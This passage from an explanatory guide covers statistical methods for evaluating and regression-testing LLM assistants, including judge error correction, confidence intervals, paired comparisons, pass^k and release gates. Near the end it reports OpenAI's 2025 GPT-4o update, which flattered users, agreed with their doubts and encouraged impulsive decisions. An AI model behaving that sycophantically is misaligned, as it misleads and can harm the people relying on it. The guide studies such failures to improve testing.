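Reporting two numbers is more useful. The *true-pass rate* is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and the *false-pass rate* is the share of bad replies that it passes. To estimate them, the developer has people grade a sample of replies and compares their verdicts with the judge's. Suppose people find 160 good replies and 40 bad ones. If the judge passes 144 of the good replies and 12 of the bad ones, its true-pass rate is 90 percent and its false-pass rate is 30 percent.

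The pass rate that the judge reports is a mixture of the two:

observed rate = true rate × true-pass rate + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a new prompt reduces the share of good replies from 80 to 75 percent, and the judge passes 90 percent of good replies and 30 percent of bad ones. Before the change, the judge passes 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30, or 78 percent of all replies. Afterwards it passes 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 75 percent. The measured fall is three points instead of five, and a developer might dismiss it as noise. The correction turns 78 percent back into (0.78 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 80 percent.

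With this judge, a perfect assistant would score 90 percent and a useless one 30 percent, so any real change shrinks to 60 percent of its size. The correction restores the size of the change, but it enlarges random errors in the observed rate by the same factor, so it doesn't make a small change easier to distinguish from noise. If the judge passed good and bad replies equally often, its verdicts would give no information about quality, and the formula would divide by zero.

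The two pass rates are also estimates. The false-pass rate is based on only 40 bad replies. If the judge had passed 14 of them instead of 12, the rate would have been 35 percent instead of 30, and the correction would have changed an observed 78 percent to 78.2 percent instead of 80. The developer can improve this estimate by finding more bad replies, as long as they resemble the bad replies the assistant normally produces.

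A more serious problem is that the judge's error rates may change along with the assistant. Suppose 75 percent of the replies are good under the new prompt, but the prompt also makes replies longer, and the judge now passes 35 percent of the bad ones. The observed rate would be 76.25 percent, which the old correction would turn into 77.1 percent. People should therefore grade a fresh sample whenever a change alters the style of the replies.

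The correction is least useful for rare failures. Suppose the assistant promises too much in 2 of every 1,000 replies. This judge would wrongly fail about 100 of the 998 good replies and catch one or two of the bad ones. Almost all the failures it counted would be false alarms, and a tiny error in the estimated true-pass rate would outweigh the real failures. Someone at the shop could read the hundred or so failed replies and pick out the real violations, but they would still miss 30 percent of all violations on average, because the judge passes that share of bad replies.

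## How many runs are needed before a result means anything?

Suppose the refund assistant passes 90 of 100 test cases, and the graders make no mistakes. With a different hundred cases, the score might have been 87 or 93. If the developer ran the same hundred again, a few results would probably change too. So the 90 percent is an estimate, and the developer needs to know how far off it could be.

### Two layers of chance

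Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied standard methods from experimental science to language model tests. Miller treats the cases in a suite as a random sample from a much larger population of possible cases. Each case i has its own probability of passing, xᵢ. Chance enters first in which cases end up in the suite, since some are harder than others, and again in how each trial turns out. With one trial on each of n cases, the two layers add up:

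variance of the score = (variance of xᵢ across cases + average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)) / n

If the developer runs every case K times and averages the verdicts, only the second term shrinks, to 1/K of its size, whereas adding cases reduces both terms. In Miller's example, the pass probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, which makes the first term 1/12 and the second 1/6. Two runs per case then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

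For pass-or-fail verdicts with one trial per case, the two terms always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall pass rate. The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the score and the true rate:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 90 passes in 100 cases, it is 3 points.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs. They ran twelve coding-agent set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Each set-up's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not help. One agent solved 34.4 percent of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs.

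Every run used the same 500 problems, so the 1.5 points of variation between runs don't include the effect of the choice of problems. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for a single run of this agent, so the choice of problems must also contribute about 1.5 points. Averaging ten runs would reduce the total to about 1.6, but no number of runs would bring it below 1.5. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents typically takes nine runs of each, and a 1-point difference takes 36. That many runs can show that one agent is better on these 500 problems, but not that it is better on software problems in general.

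Sometimes only the fixed set matters, as in a driving theory test with published questions, an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). The shop, however, wants to know about customers whose messages only resemble its test cases, so both layers matter. For the same reason, running 20 cases ten times each is not the same as running 200 cases, and the developer should average the ten verdicts on each case before calculating the standard error.

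Lowering the temperature to make results steadier is a mistake unless customers will get the lower temperature too. Miller imagines a model answering true-or-false questions, with its chances of being right spread evenly between zero and one. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes zero or one. This removes the variance from randomly sampling answers, but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is unchanged, but averaging repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it. Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If the chances were spread evenly between one third and one, the model would score 67 percent on average at the original temperature and 75 percent at zero.

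### Error bars on small suites

The usual 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For 90 passes in 100 cases, it runs from 84 to 96 percent. If testers kept drawing new suites and calculating intervals this way, about 95 percent of the intervals should contain the true rate.

This method relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. With few cases, the approximation is poor. An assistant that passes 18 of 20 cases gets an interval from 77 to 103 percent. If it passes all 20, the standard error is zero, which would mean that its true pass rate is certainly 100 percent.

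Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small test suites with known true rates. With 100 cases, the supposed 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller suites did worse. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which statisticians have used since 1927:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

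The Wilson interval for 18 passes out of 20 is 70 to 97 percent, and for 20 out of 20 it is 84 to 100 percent. The simulations slightly favour the Bayesian method because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. The Wilson interval doesn't use that assumption and did about as well, so it is the safer default for a single pass rate.

### Cases that resemble each other

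All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. The refund suite probably breaks this assumption, since the developer wrote several cases about Dave's supposed promise, and an assistant that falls for one version will tend to fall for the others. Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*, which adds a term for every pair of different cases i and j in the same group:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

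Here sᵢ is the score on case i and s̄ is the average score. If cases in a group tend to pass or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10 percent larger on another reading test.

A simpler formula helps in planning a suite. With m cases in each group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups. Suppose the refund suite has ten situations with ten versions of each, and ρ is 0.5. The factor is then about 2.3. If 90 of the 100 cases pass, the standard error is about 7 percentage points instead of 3, which is about what 18 unrelated cases would give.

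*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Qiu tested a small model on school arithmetic problems made from templates, which keep a problem's structure and change its details. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score about half the time. Grouping matters much less when the problems in a group are only loosely related. For SWE-bench Verified, ρ was typically only 0.03 for problems from the same software project.

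Clustered methods also need a fair number of groups. With ten templates, resampling whole templates, which is close to what Miller recommends, gave intervals that contained the true value only 85 percent of the time. With problems from a single software project, the same approach gave intervals that never contained it, because one project gives no information about how projects differ. Qiu got good results by estimating ρ from earlier tests with more varied problems and widening the intervals accordingly. For the shop, it is better to write more situations and fewer versions of Dave's promise.

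### Comparing two prompts

The developer now rewrites the system prompt and runs the old and new versions on the same 200 cases. The old prompt passes 180 and the new one 174, so the score falls by three points, from 90 to 87 percent. If the developer had tested the two prompts on different cases, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.1² + 2.4²), or 3.2 points.

Using the same cases allows a more precise *paired* comparison. A hard case tends to be hard for both prompts, so much of the first layer of chance cancels out when the developer looks at the change on each case. Here 14 cases got worse, 8 got better and 178 stayed the same. Scoring these as −1, +1 and 0 gives:

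standard error = √((share of cases that changed − net change²) / n) = √((0.11 − 0.03²) / 200) ≈ 2.3 points

The 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 7.6 points to a gain of 1.6, so the result does not show that the new prompt is worse. McNemar's test, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses to compare agents, uses only the cases that changed. If each of these 22 cases were equally likely to get better or worse, a split at least as uneven as the observed 14 to 8 would occur 29 percent of the time.

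The test doesn't show that the new prompt is safe, either. *Power* is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. With 200 cases and this rate of disagreement, a real fall of three points would be detected only about a quarter of the time. For 80 percent power, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the number of cases needed is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / difference² = 7.85 × 0.109 / 0.03² ≈ 950

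Miller reaches a similar figure of 969 for a three-point difference under other assumptions. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases.

A test with 50 cases has an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in score only if the drop is at least about 14 points, even when the new prompt makes some cases worse and none better. Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 cases still makes sense, because early changes to a system often have effects that large. A developer making small improvements to a good prompt needs many more cases.

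Repeated trials can replace some of the test cases a comparison would otherwise need. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that, in a paired comparison, results usually vary more between repeated answers to the same problem than with the choice of problems, so averaging over trials helps a great deal. The reverse was true in some cases, such as one programming test at a temperature of 0.2. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 problems. For typical models that solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison with one trial per problem needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

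The shop can measure the second layer, the variation between trials, by running the old prompt twice. If the verdicts differ on 8 percent of cases and the new prompt is equally variable, this variation contributes 0.08 of the total variance of 0.109. Running five trials per case would cut that contribution to 0.016, and about 390 cases would be enough instead of 950. But this would take nearly 2,000 runs per prompt, about twice as many as before. Repeating trials saves the work of writing cases, but for a fixed number of runs, new cases are always at least as informative as repeats.

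### Real changes on individual cases

A small net change can hide large changes in both directions. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, looked for them with the *Reliable Change Index*, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error would explain. Cacioli asked old and new versions of two small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each, and calculated for every question:

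index = (new pass rate − old pass rate) / standard error of the difference

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. The average score rose by 2.8 points between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. By this measure, 306 questions improved and 254 got worse. The median size of these changes was nine answers in ten.

The index is less reliable for cases with middling pass rates, because Cacioli used one standard error for every question. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, and each is tried ten times, about half of such comparisons would cross the threshold by luck. Luck can't explain changes of nine answers in ten, but it would matter for a refund case where the assistant offers a voucher in half its replies.

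Cacioli also compared two versions of Llama using single runs at temperature zero. These runs missed 42 percent of the questions that had reliably changed according to the index, and 25 percent of the changes they showed were not reliable. So some of the shop's 22 changed cases may be due to chance, and some of the 178 unchanged ones may have become less reliable. The developer can run the 22 cases ten more times with each prompt, leaving out the original trials because they were used to choose the cases. Testing all 200 cases individually at the 5 percent level would produce about ten false alarms even if nothing had changed.

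### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average pass rate also doesn't show how consistent a system is. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k in a test of customer service agents.

To estimate them, the tester runs each case n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c:

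pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The tester calculates these for each case and then averages over the cases. If a case passes 8 of 10 trials, pass^3 is 56/120, or 47 percent. Cubing the observed rate of 80 percent would give 51 percent, and this shortcut gives too high an estimate on average. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formulas also assume one trial doesn't affect the next. This is another reason to reset the test database.

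The average pass rate does not determine pass^k:

| How success is spread over the cases | Average pass rate | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every case succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 43% |
| Half always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 90% | 58% |
| Nine in ten always succeed, one in ten never does | 90% | 90% |

Real systems tend to succeed much more often on some problems than on others. The coding agent that solved 34.4 percent of problems on average had a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent. If every problem had been equally hard for it, those figures would have been 88 percent and 0.5 percent. Recent models also show a gap between the two measures. On one group of 48 analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54 percent of tasks, but all three times on only 31 percent. On another group of 18 tasks, its results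 were consistent because it failed every attempt.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times to measure reliability. A team with a smaller budget could reserve repeated trials for cases where a single bad reply would be expensive.

### When no failures appear

Suppose the developer tests 300 different customer messages and the assistant never promises too much. If the assistant's true failure rate were p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 percent. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

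Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for such researchers, also advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects. The same question applies when a grader finds no bad promises, because it may have missed some.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to public safety tests. If a model produces no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful outputs is 0.57 percent. With none on 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14 percent. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would produce none in a 313-prompt test 73 percent of the time.

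The trials have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same few messages are not. Suppose the assistant promises too much whenever a message involves a gift card, which is one message in a hundred, and never otherwise. If the developer picks three messages at random and runs each a hundred times, all 300 trials will miss the problem 97 percent of the time. With 300 different messages picked at random, they will miss it only 5 percent of the time.

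The bound also covers only inputs drawn from the same population as the tested ones. If the 300 messages were a random sample of what customers sent in June, the shop can conclude that the failure rate for such messages is probably below 1 percent. It can't apply that figure to the Christmas rush if customers ask for different things then, or to someone who keeps rewording a request until the assistant offers too much. Estimating the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample requires further assumptions about how they are distributed.

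## How do developers catch regressions when a prompt or model changes?

A *regression* is a case, or a group of cases, that worked before a change and fails after it. Programmers look for regressions by rerunning all their old tests after every change. For a function like `payable`, one failed test is enough to show that an edit broke something.

The refund assistant will change often. The developer will reword the system prompt, the provider will release new models, and the shop will update the returns policy that the assistant looks up. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that all these kinds of change can alter behaviour without a visible change to the application's code.

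### From single cases to slices

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argue that developers should still rerun old tests but need to interpret the results differently. They asked five OpenAI models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, to label comments as toxic or harmless, using four prompts at temperature zero. They treated each move from one model to another as an update, and across these updates 10.9 percent of individual answers went from right to wrong. Even when an update raised overall accuracy, it usually broke at least one answer that had been right, so a developer who rejected every change that broke a case would hardly ever change anything.

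The overall score can stay level while one group of users gets much worse service. In a set of 174 GitHub discussions, 90 percent of the regressions were on toxic discussions, although only 42.5 percent of the discussions were toxic. In another set, only 41 of 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that labelled everything harmless would have scored 95.9 percent, higher than any of the 20 combinations of model and prompt.

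Ma and colleagues therefore recommend testing by *slice*, a group of related cases whose pass rate the developer tracks separately. A slice fails only if its pass rate falls by more than a chosen amount. Take the two refund prompts that passed 180 and 174 of the same 200 cases, a difference that could easily have been chance. Suppose the cases belong to four slices:

| Slice | Cases | Old prompt passes | New prompt passes | Got worse | Got better |
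|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refunds | 80 | 76 | 78 | 1 | 3 |
| Supposed promises by employees | 40 | 34 | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Upset customers | 40 | 36 | 26 | 11 | 1 |
| Missing order details | 40 | 34 | 33 | 2 | 1 |

Among the upset customers, 11 cases got worse and one got better. If each of those 12 were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur about 0.6 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of four slices would look this bad by luck is still only about 2.5 percent. So the developer has good reason to hold back the new prompt, which the overall score did not provide. (The calculation assumes independent cases, so it is too confident if the 40 upset customers are versions of a few situations.)

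The developer has to choose the slices, or groups of test cases, before seeing the results. Someone who keeps regrouping the cases afterwards, for example by message length, will eventually find a group that got worse by chance.

### Keeping everything else the same

If the prompt, model and test cases all change in the same week, nobody can tell which change lowered the score. Developers should save every version of the system prompt, along with the tool descriptions, settings, harness and exact name of the model it ran on.

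Old prompts are worth keeping because a new model may work better with one of them. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, a detailed instruction scored highest on the 1,000 comments for four of the models, but on the newest model it scored 8.7 points below a short instruction with two examples.

The developer should also *pin* the model by requesting a fixed, dated version instead of a general name. In 2023, the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" referred first to a March version and later to a June version. On the same comments, the simplest prompt scored 9.6 points lower with the June version, while the prompt with examples scored about four points higher. Pinning only delays a change of model, though. OpenAI had already scheduled four of the five models for retirement in 2024.

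The evaluation suite, including its graders, has to stay fixed too. If the developer adds cases or corrects a grader, they have to rerun the old version of the assistant on the revised suite, or the two scores won't be comparable.

### Changing the prompt

Developers often add general advice to a prompt in the hope that it will help everywhere. Commey tested this with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They had to extract data in a strict format, answer questions from supplied documents with citations, and follow instructions about the form of a reply. Each task had 30 cases, and each model ran once on every case under five prompts. The table compares the plain prompt with the same prompt plus a set of generic rules:

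| Cases passed | Qwen, plain | Qwen, with rules | Llama, plain | Llama, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 4 | 22 | 0 | 2 |
| Cited answers | 26 | 9 | 19 | 22 |
| Form of reply | 20 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| All 90 cases | 50 | 48 | 39 | 44 |

The rules fixed one task for Qwen and badly hurt another, but Qwen's total hardly moved, so a developer who tracked only the total would have thought the rules harmless. Testing on Llama would not have revealed the problem either, because the same rules did not hurt its cited answers.

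Commey also tried general guidance that told the model to follow each task's requirements. Qwen still passed only 21 of the cited-answer cases, five fewer than with the plain prompt. The earlier fall from 26 to 9 is too large to attribute to chance, but the checks tested for citation marks and expected words, so they don't show whether the answers were true. Larger models may also be less affected by added guidance.

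To find out which line of a prompt causes a problem, the developer can remove one line at a time and rerun the suite, a method known as *prompt ablation*. The refund prompt has five lines, so the developer tests the full prompt and five versions with one line removed from each. If the assistant handles upset customers better without the line about offering something to make up for it, that line is probably responsible.

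Ablation can mislead when prompt lines interact. If two lines do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the developer may wrongly conclude that both are useless. Testing every combination would avoid this, but it takes 32 versions for five lines and more than a million for twenty. Models also often meet unstated requirements, but do so less reliably after a model change, so a line that is redundant now can become necessary later.

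### Three faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around the models:

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
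| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions, with a bug | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The reduced effort and the bug overlapped for twelve days, and Anthropic added the length limits after fixing both. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. At first, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing users' reports of the decline from the usual variation in feedback.

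To make Opus 4.7 less wordy, engineers added two sentences to its system prompt instructing it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final response, unless the task required more detail. They tested the prompt for several weeks. None of the evaluations they ran showed a regression, so they released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on April 20. The earlier tests had missed the problem because they included no evaluation sensitive to it. Anthropic had known that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it better at hard problems, so performance on hard problems was an obvious thing to test.

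Anthropic doesn't give the size of that evaluation or a margin of error. With enough evaluations, one will fall by 3 percent by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when the scores of both models drop. Anthropic says the limits hurt results in combination with other prompt changes, so testing the same two sentences in an older prompt might have found no drop.

The tests did show the effects of the reduced reasoning effort, which were slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic judged this a good trade, but users disagreed. An evaluation can measure how much a change lowers quality, but somebody still has to decide whether customers would accept the drop.

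The bug was in ordinary code. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the harness was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save money and time. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. The model continued with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

Human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and employees' own use of the tool all failed to catch this fault. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which a suite of short, fresh conversations would never include. For the refund assistant, the equivalent would be a chat that a customer leaves open and returns to after lunch. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the tool displayed reasoning, which suppressed the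 fault in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

Anthropic now runs a broad suite of tests on each model every time it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and it continues to test the effect of lines in the prompt by removing them. It also wants more of its employees to use the exact version of Claude Code that customers get.

### Changing the model

Switching to a newer model without changing the prompt may not improve results on a particular task, even though newer models usually have higher average scores than the ones they replace. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models with two fixed prompts. The models graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and the study compared their grades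 with people's. Newer versions were not consistently better judges.

Under the simpler prompt, Llama 3.1 matched the human grades far more often than Llama 3 did, but 6.7 percent of judgements went from right to wrong. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of Llama 3's correct judgements, but their accuracy figures fit only if it is a share of all judgements. Llama 3 was right only about 23 percent of the time, so Llama 3.1 got more than a quarter of those correct judgements wrong. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, 28.0 percent of all judgements went from right to wrong, nearly half of those that GPT-4o Mini had got right. At the other extreme, the figure was 2.3 percent between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

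Whether GPT-5 Mini was a more accurate judge than GPT-4o Mini depended on the prompt. Its accuracy was about 20 points lower with the simpler prompt, but one to six points higher with a prompt that had the model rate how well the passage answered a list of set questions. Nobody could have known which prompt suited the new model without testing both.

If the provider updates the model judge, the pass rate of the shop's assistant may rise or fall even though the assistant has not changed. Before switching judges, the developer can have the new one grade saved replies that people have already graded.

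Developers would save a lot of work if they could tell which cases an update will break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in six updates of small open models, using tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Some signs came from a single model, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compared the two versions, such as how much more probability the new model assigned to its own answer than the old model assigned to that same answer.

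They scored each sign by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen regression as riskier than a randomly chosen case that did not regress. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. No sign was best for every task or update. The new model's confidence predicted regressions best on multiple-choice questions, while comparisons between versions helped more often on hard mathematics and code.

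The high scores also depended on knowing which answers the old model had got right. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on the questions the old model had answered correctly, but only 0.59 to 0.63 on all the questions. If the old answer was right, a regression means that the new answer is wrong, and low confidence is a fair sign of that. But confidence is also low on questions that both models get wrong, which are not regressions, and in live use nobody knows which questions those are.

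Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model. This fixes some regressions but loses some answers that only the new model gets right. One of the three examples they discuss had a clear net gain of 1.8 percentage points, or about three more problems solved out of 164 programming problems. They also chose the warning sign used to identify risky requests after seeing the results, so developers would probably do worse.

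A new model can reverse an answer that had not seemed close, whereas a rounding error or a change of wording mostly affects close choices. To test whether regressions occur mainly where the model was wavering, Ma and colleagues asked for each label 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. In 63.8 percent of regressions, the model gave the same label every time.

### Choosing what to rerun

A full suite can be expensive to run after every change, especially for agents that take many steps on each case. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, propose a way to find the likely regressions with fewer runs:

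1. Run the old version on every case, and record whether it passed and how the agent worked, for example what share of its steps it spent on testing.
2. Use a search algorithm to divide the cases into slices in which the agent worked in similar ways and nearly always passed or nearly always failed.
3. After a change, run the new version on one to four cases from each slice.
4. Rank the slices by how much the results and the agent's way of working have changed, and examine those at the top first.

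They tried this with a coding agent on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified:

| Change | Problems solved | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% → 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for running commands | 37.8% → 62.4% | 12 of 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Opus 4.5 | 71.4% → 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 → Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% → 63.4% | 13 of 52 |

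Both prompt changes came from the agent's real development history. The harmful one mainly renamed the command for submitting a solution and told the agent to finish all its reading, editing and testing before using it. The agent solved 29 fewer problems after this change, even though the change seems sensible. The drop of 5.8 points is probably not due to chance, because another coding agent's score on the same problems had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs.

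The counts of worsened slices are less trustworthy. Muse and colleagues counted a slice as worse if it had even one more failure than before, and most slices had only a handful of cases. They also built the slices from the old version's results, so a problem that the agent solved by luck would tend to end up in a slice of successes, where its result could only get worse. Even an unchanged agent would probably seem to regress on some slices in a second run.

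CASPER scored 8 to 49 percent better than a random order on a measure of how early the regressed slices appeared in the ranking. A random order is a weak baseline because it ignores the trial runs on the new version. A harder test would compare CASPER with a simple ranking of slices by how many of their sampled cases had started to fail. Sampling four cases from each of 52 slices also means running 208 of the 500 problems, which limits how much testing the method saves.

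### Setting a threshold for release

Before looking at the results, the developer should decide what would stop a release. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a *compatibility gate*, which holds an update for review if it misses the requirement for any category of risk. In the paper's example of a coding assistant, more than 95 percent of the database code must pass its tests, all structured output must be in the right format, and none of the code may fail a security check. The refund assistant could have a strict limit on excessive promises and a looser one on replies that are too long.

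Chishti and colleagues tried the idea by hand on seven Claude models, with 25 programming prompts and three to five runs of each. Database and login code stayed stable across models, but structured output varied. Some models returned empty data, and one wrapped its output in unrequested information. One function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, which they take as a sign of an unannounced change by the provider. With so few runs, ordinary variation is at least as good an explanation.

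Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and regard finding better ones as an open problem. Suppose a developer requires at least 95 passes on a slice of 100 cases. A version with a true pass rate of 96 percent will fail this test 21 percent of the time, while a version with a true rate of 93 percent will pass it 29 percent of the time. Testing more cases would reduce both kinds of error.

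Testing more slices also produces more false alarms. With ten independent slices and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. The developer can rerun a failed slice with fresh trials before rejecting the change. A single confirmed case of a serious failure, such as a promise of $1,200, may be reason enough to stop.

A release test that only compares each version with the previous one can miss a gradual decline in quality. Five updates that each lower the score by one point may all pass, leaving the assistant five points worse. Developers should therefore also set a fixed minimum score.

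### When the measured results look good

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's usual evaluations had generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the new model in an *A/B test* had seemed to like it.

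Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The company released the model despite the testers' concerns because its quantitative results were good. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about a day.

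The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

The A/B test relied on much the same kind of feedback, including thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between replies. The flaw therefore improved the results of a test that should have exposed it, and a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The shop could make the same mistake with customer satisfaction scores, since customers will give high scores to an assistant that hands out $20 vouchers.

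Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. A company can't cancel every release that feels slightly off to somebody, but it can respond to that feeling by writing new test cases. Testing the model on a few hundred conversations in which the user is wrong but wants to be told they are right might well have let OpenAI measure what made the testers uneasy. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the A/B tests look good.

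### During and after release

OpenAI's update reached all its users within about a day. A *gradual rollout* gives the new version to a small share of users first, so fewer people encounter faults that the tests missed. Anthropic plans to use gradual rollouts for changes that might make Claude Code less intelligent, along with *soak periods*, in which a change has to run for some time before going further.

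The wait matters because faults appear slowly in a small rollout. If the shop gives the new prompt to 5 percent of its 1,000 daily customers, a fault that affects one conversation in 200 will appear about once every four days, and somebody has to notice it. The shop should compare those customers with the other 95 percent on the same days, since a sale or a late delivery van can change the complaints from both groups.

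Commey recommends running the same automatic checks on live conversations as in the evaluation suite, and investigating when the results diverge. The shop should also rerun its fixed suite regularly even when it has changed nothing, in case the provider has changed the model. Chishti and colleagues cite a finding by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52 to 10 percent between March and June 2023. Ma and colleagues cite the same work as an example of a model changing how it formats code. A daily test that tried to run the output would have revealed the problem as soon as it began.

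## How does testing change when the system acts over many steps?

When the refund assistant answers a single message, the tester chooses nearly everything the model reads. Suppose the shop now lets it work as an agent that handles whole returns. It finds the order, books a courier, waits for the warehouse to confirm that the coat has arrived, issues the refund, corrects the stock count and writes to the customer. The tester now chooses only the first message and the starting state of the shop's records. After that, the model's input depends partly on what it has already done.

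For example, an agent may look up order A137 instead of A173. The harness then adds another customer's order to the history, and the agent uses it to send the courier to the wrong address and refund the price of the wrong coat. A tester who checked these later steps against that order would pass them all. To find the fault, the tester has to run the whole job and trace it back to the first step that went wrong.

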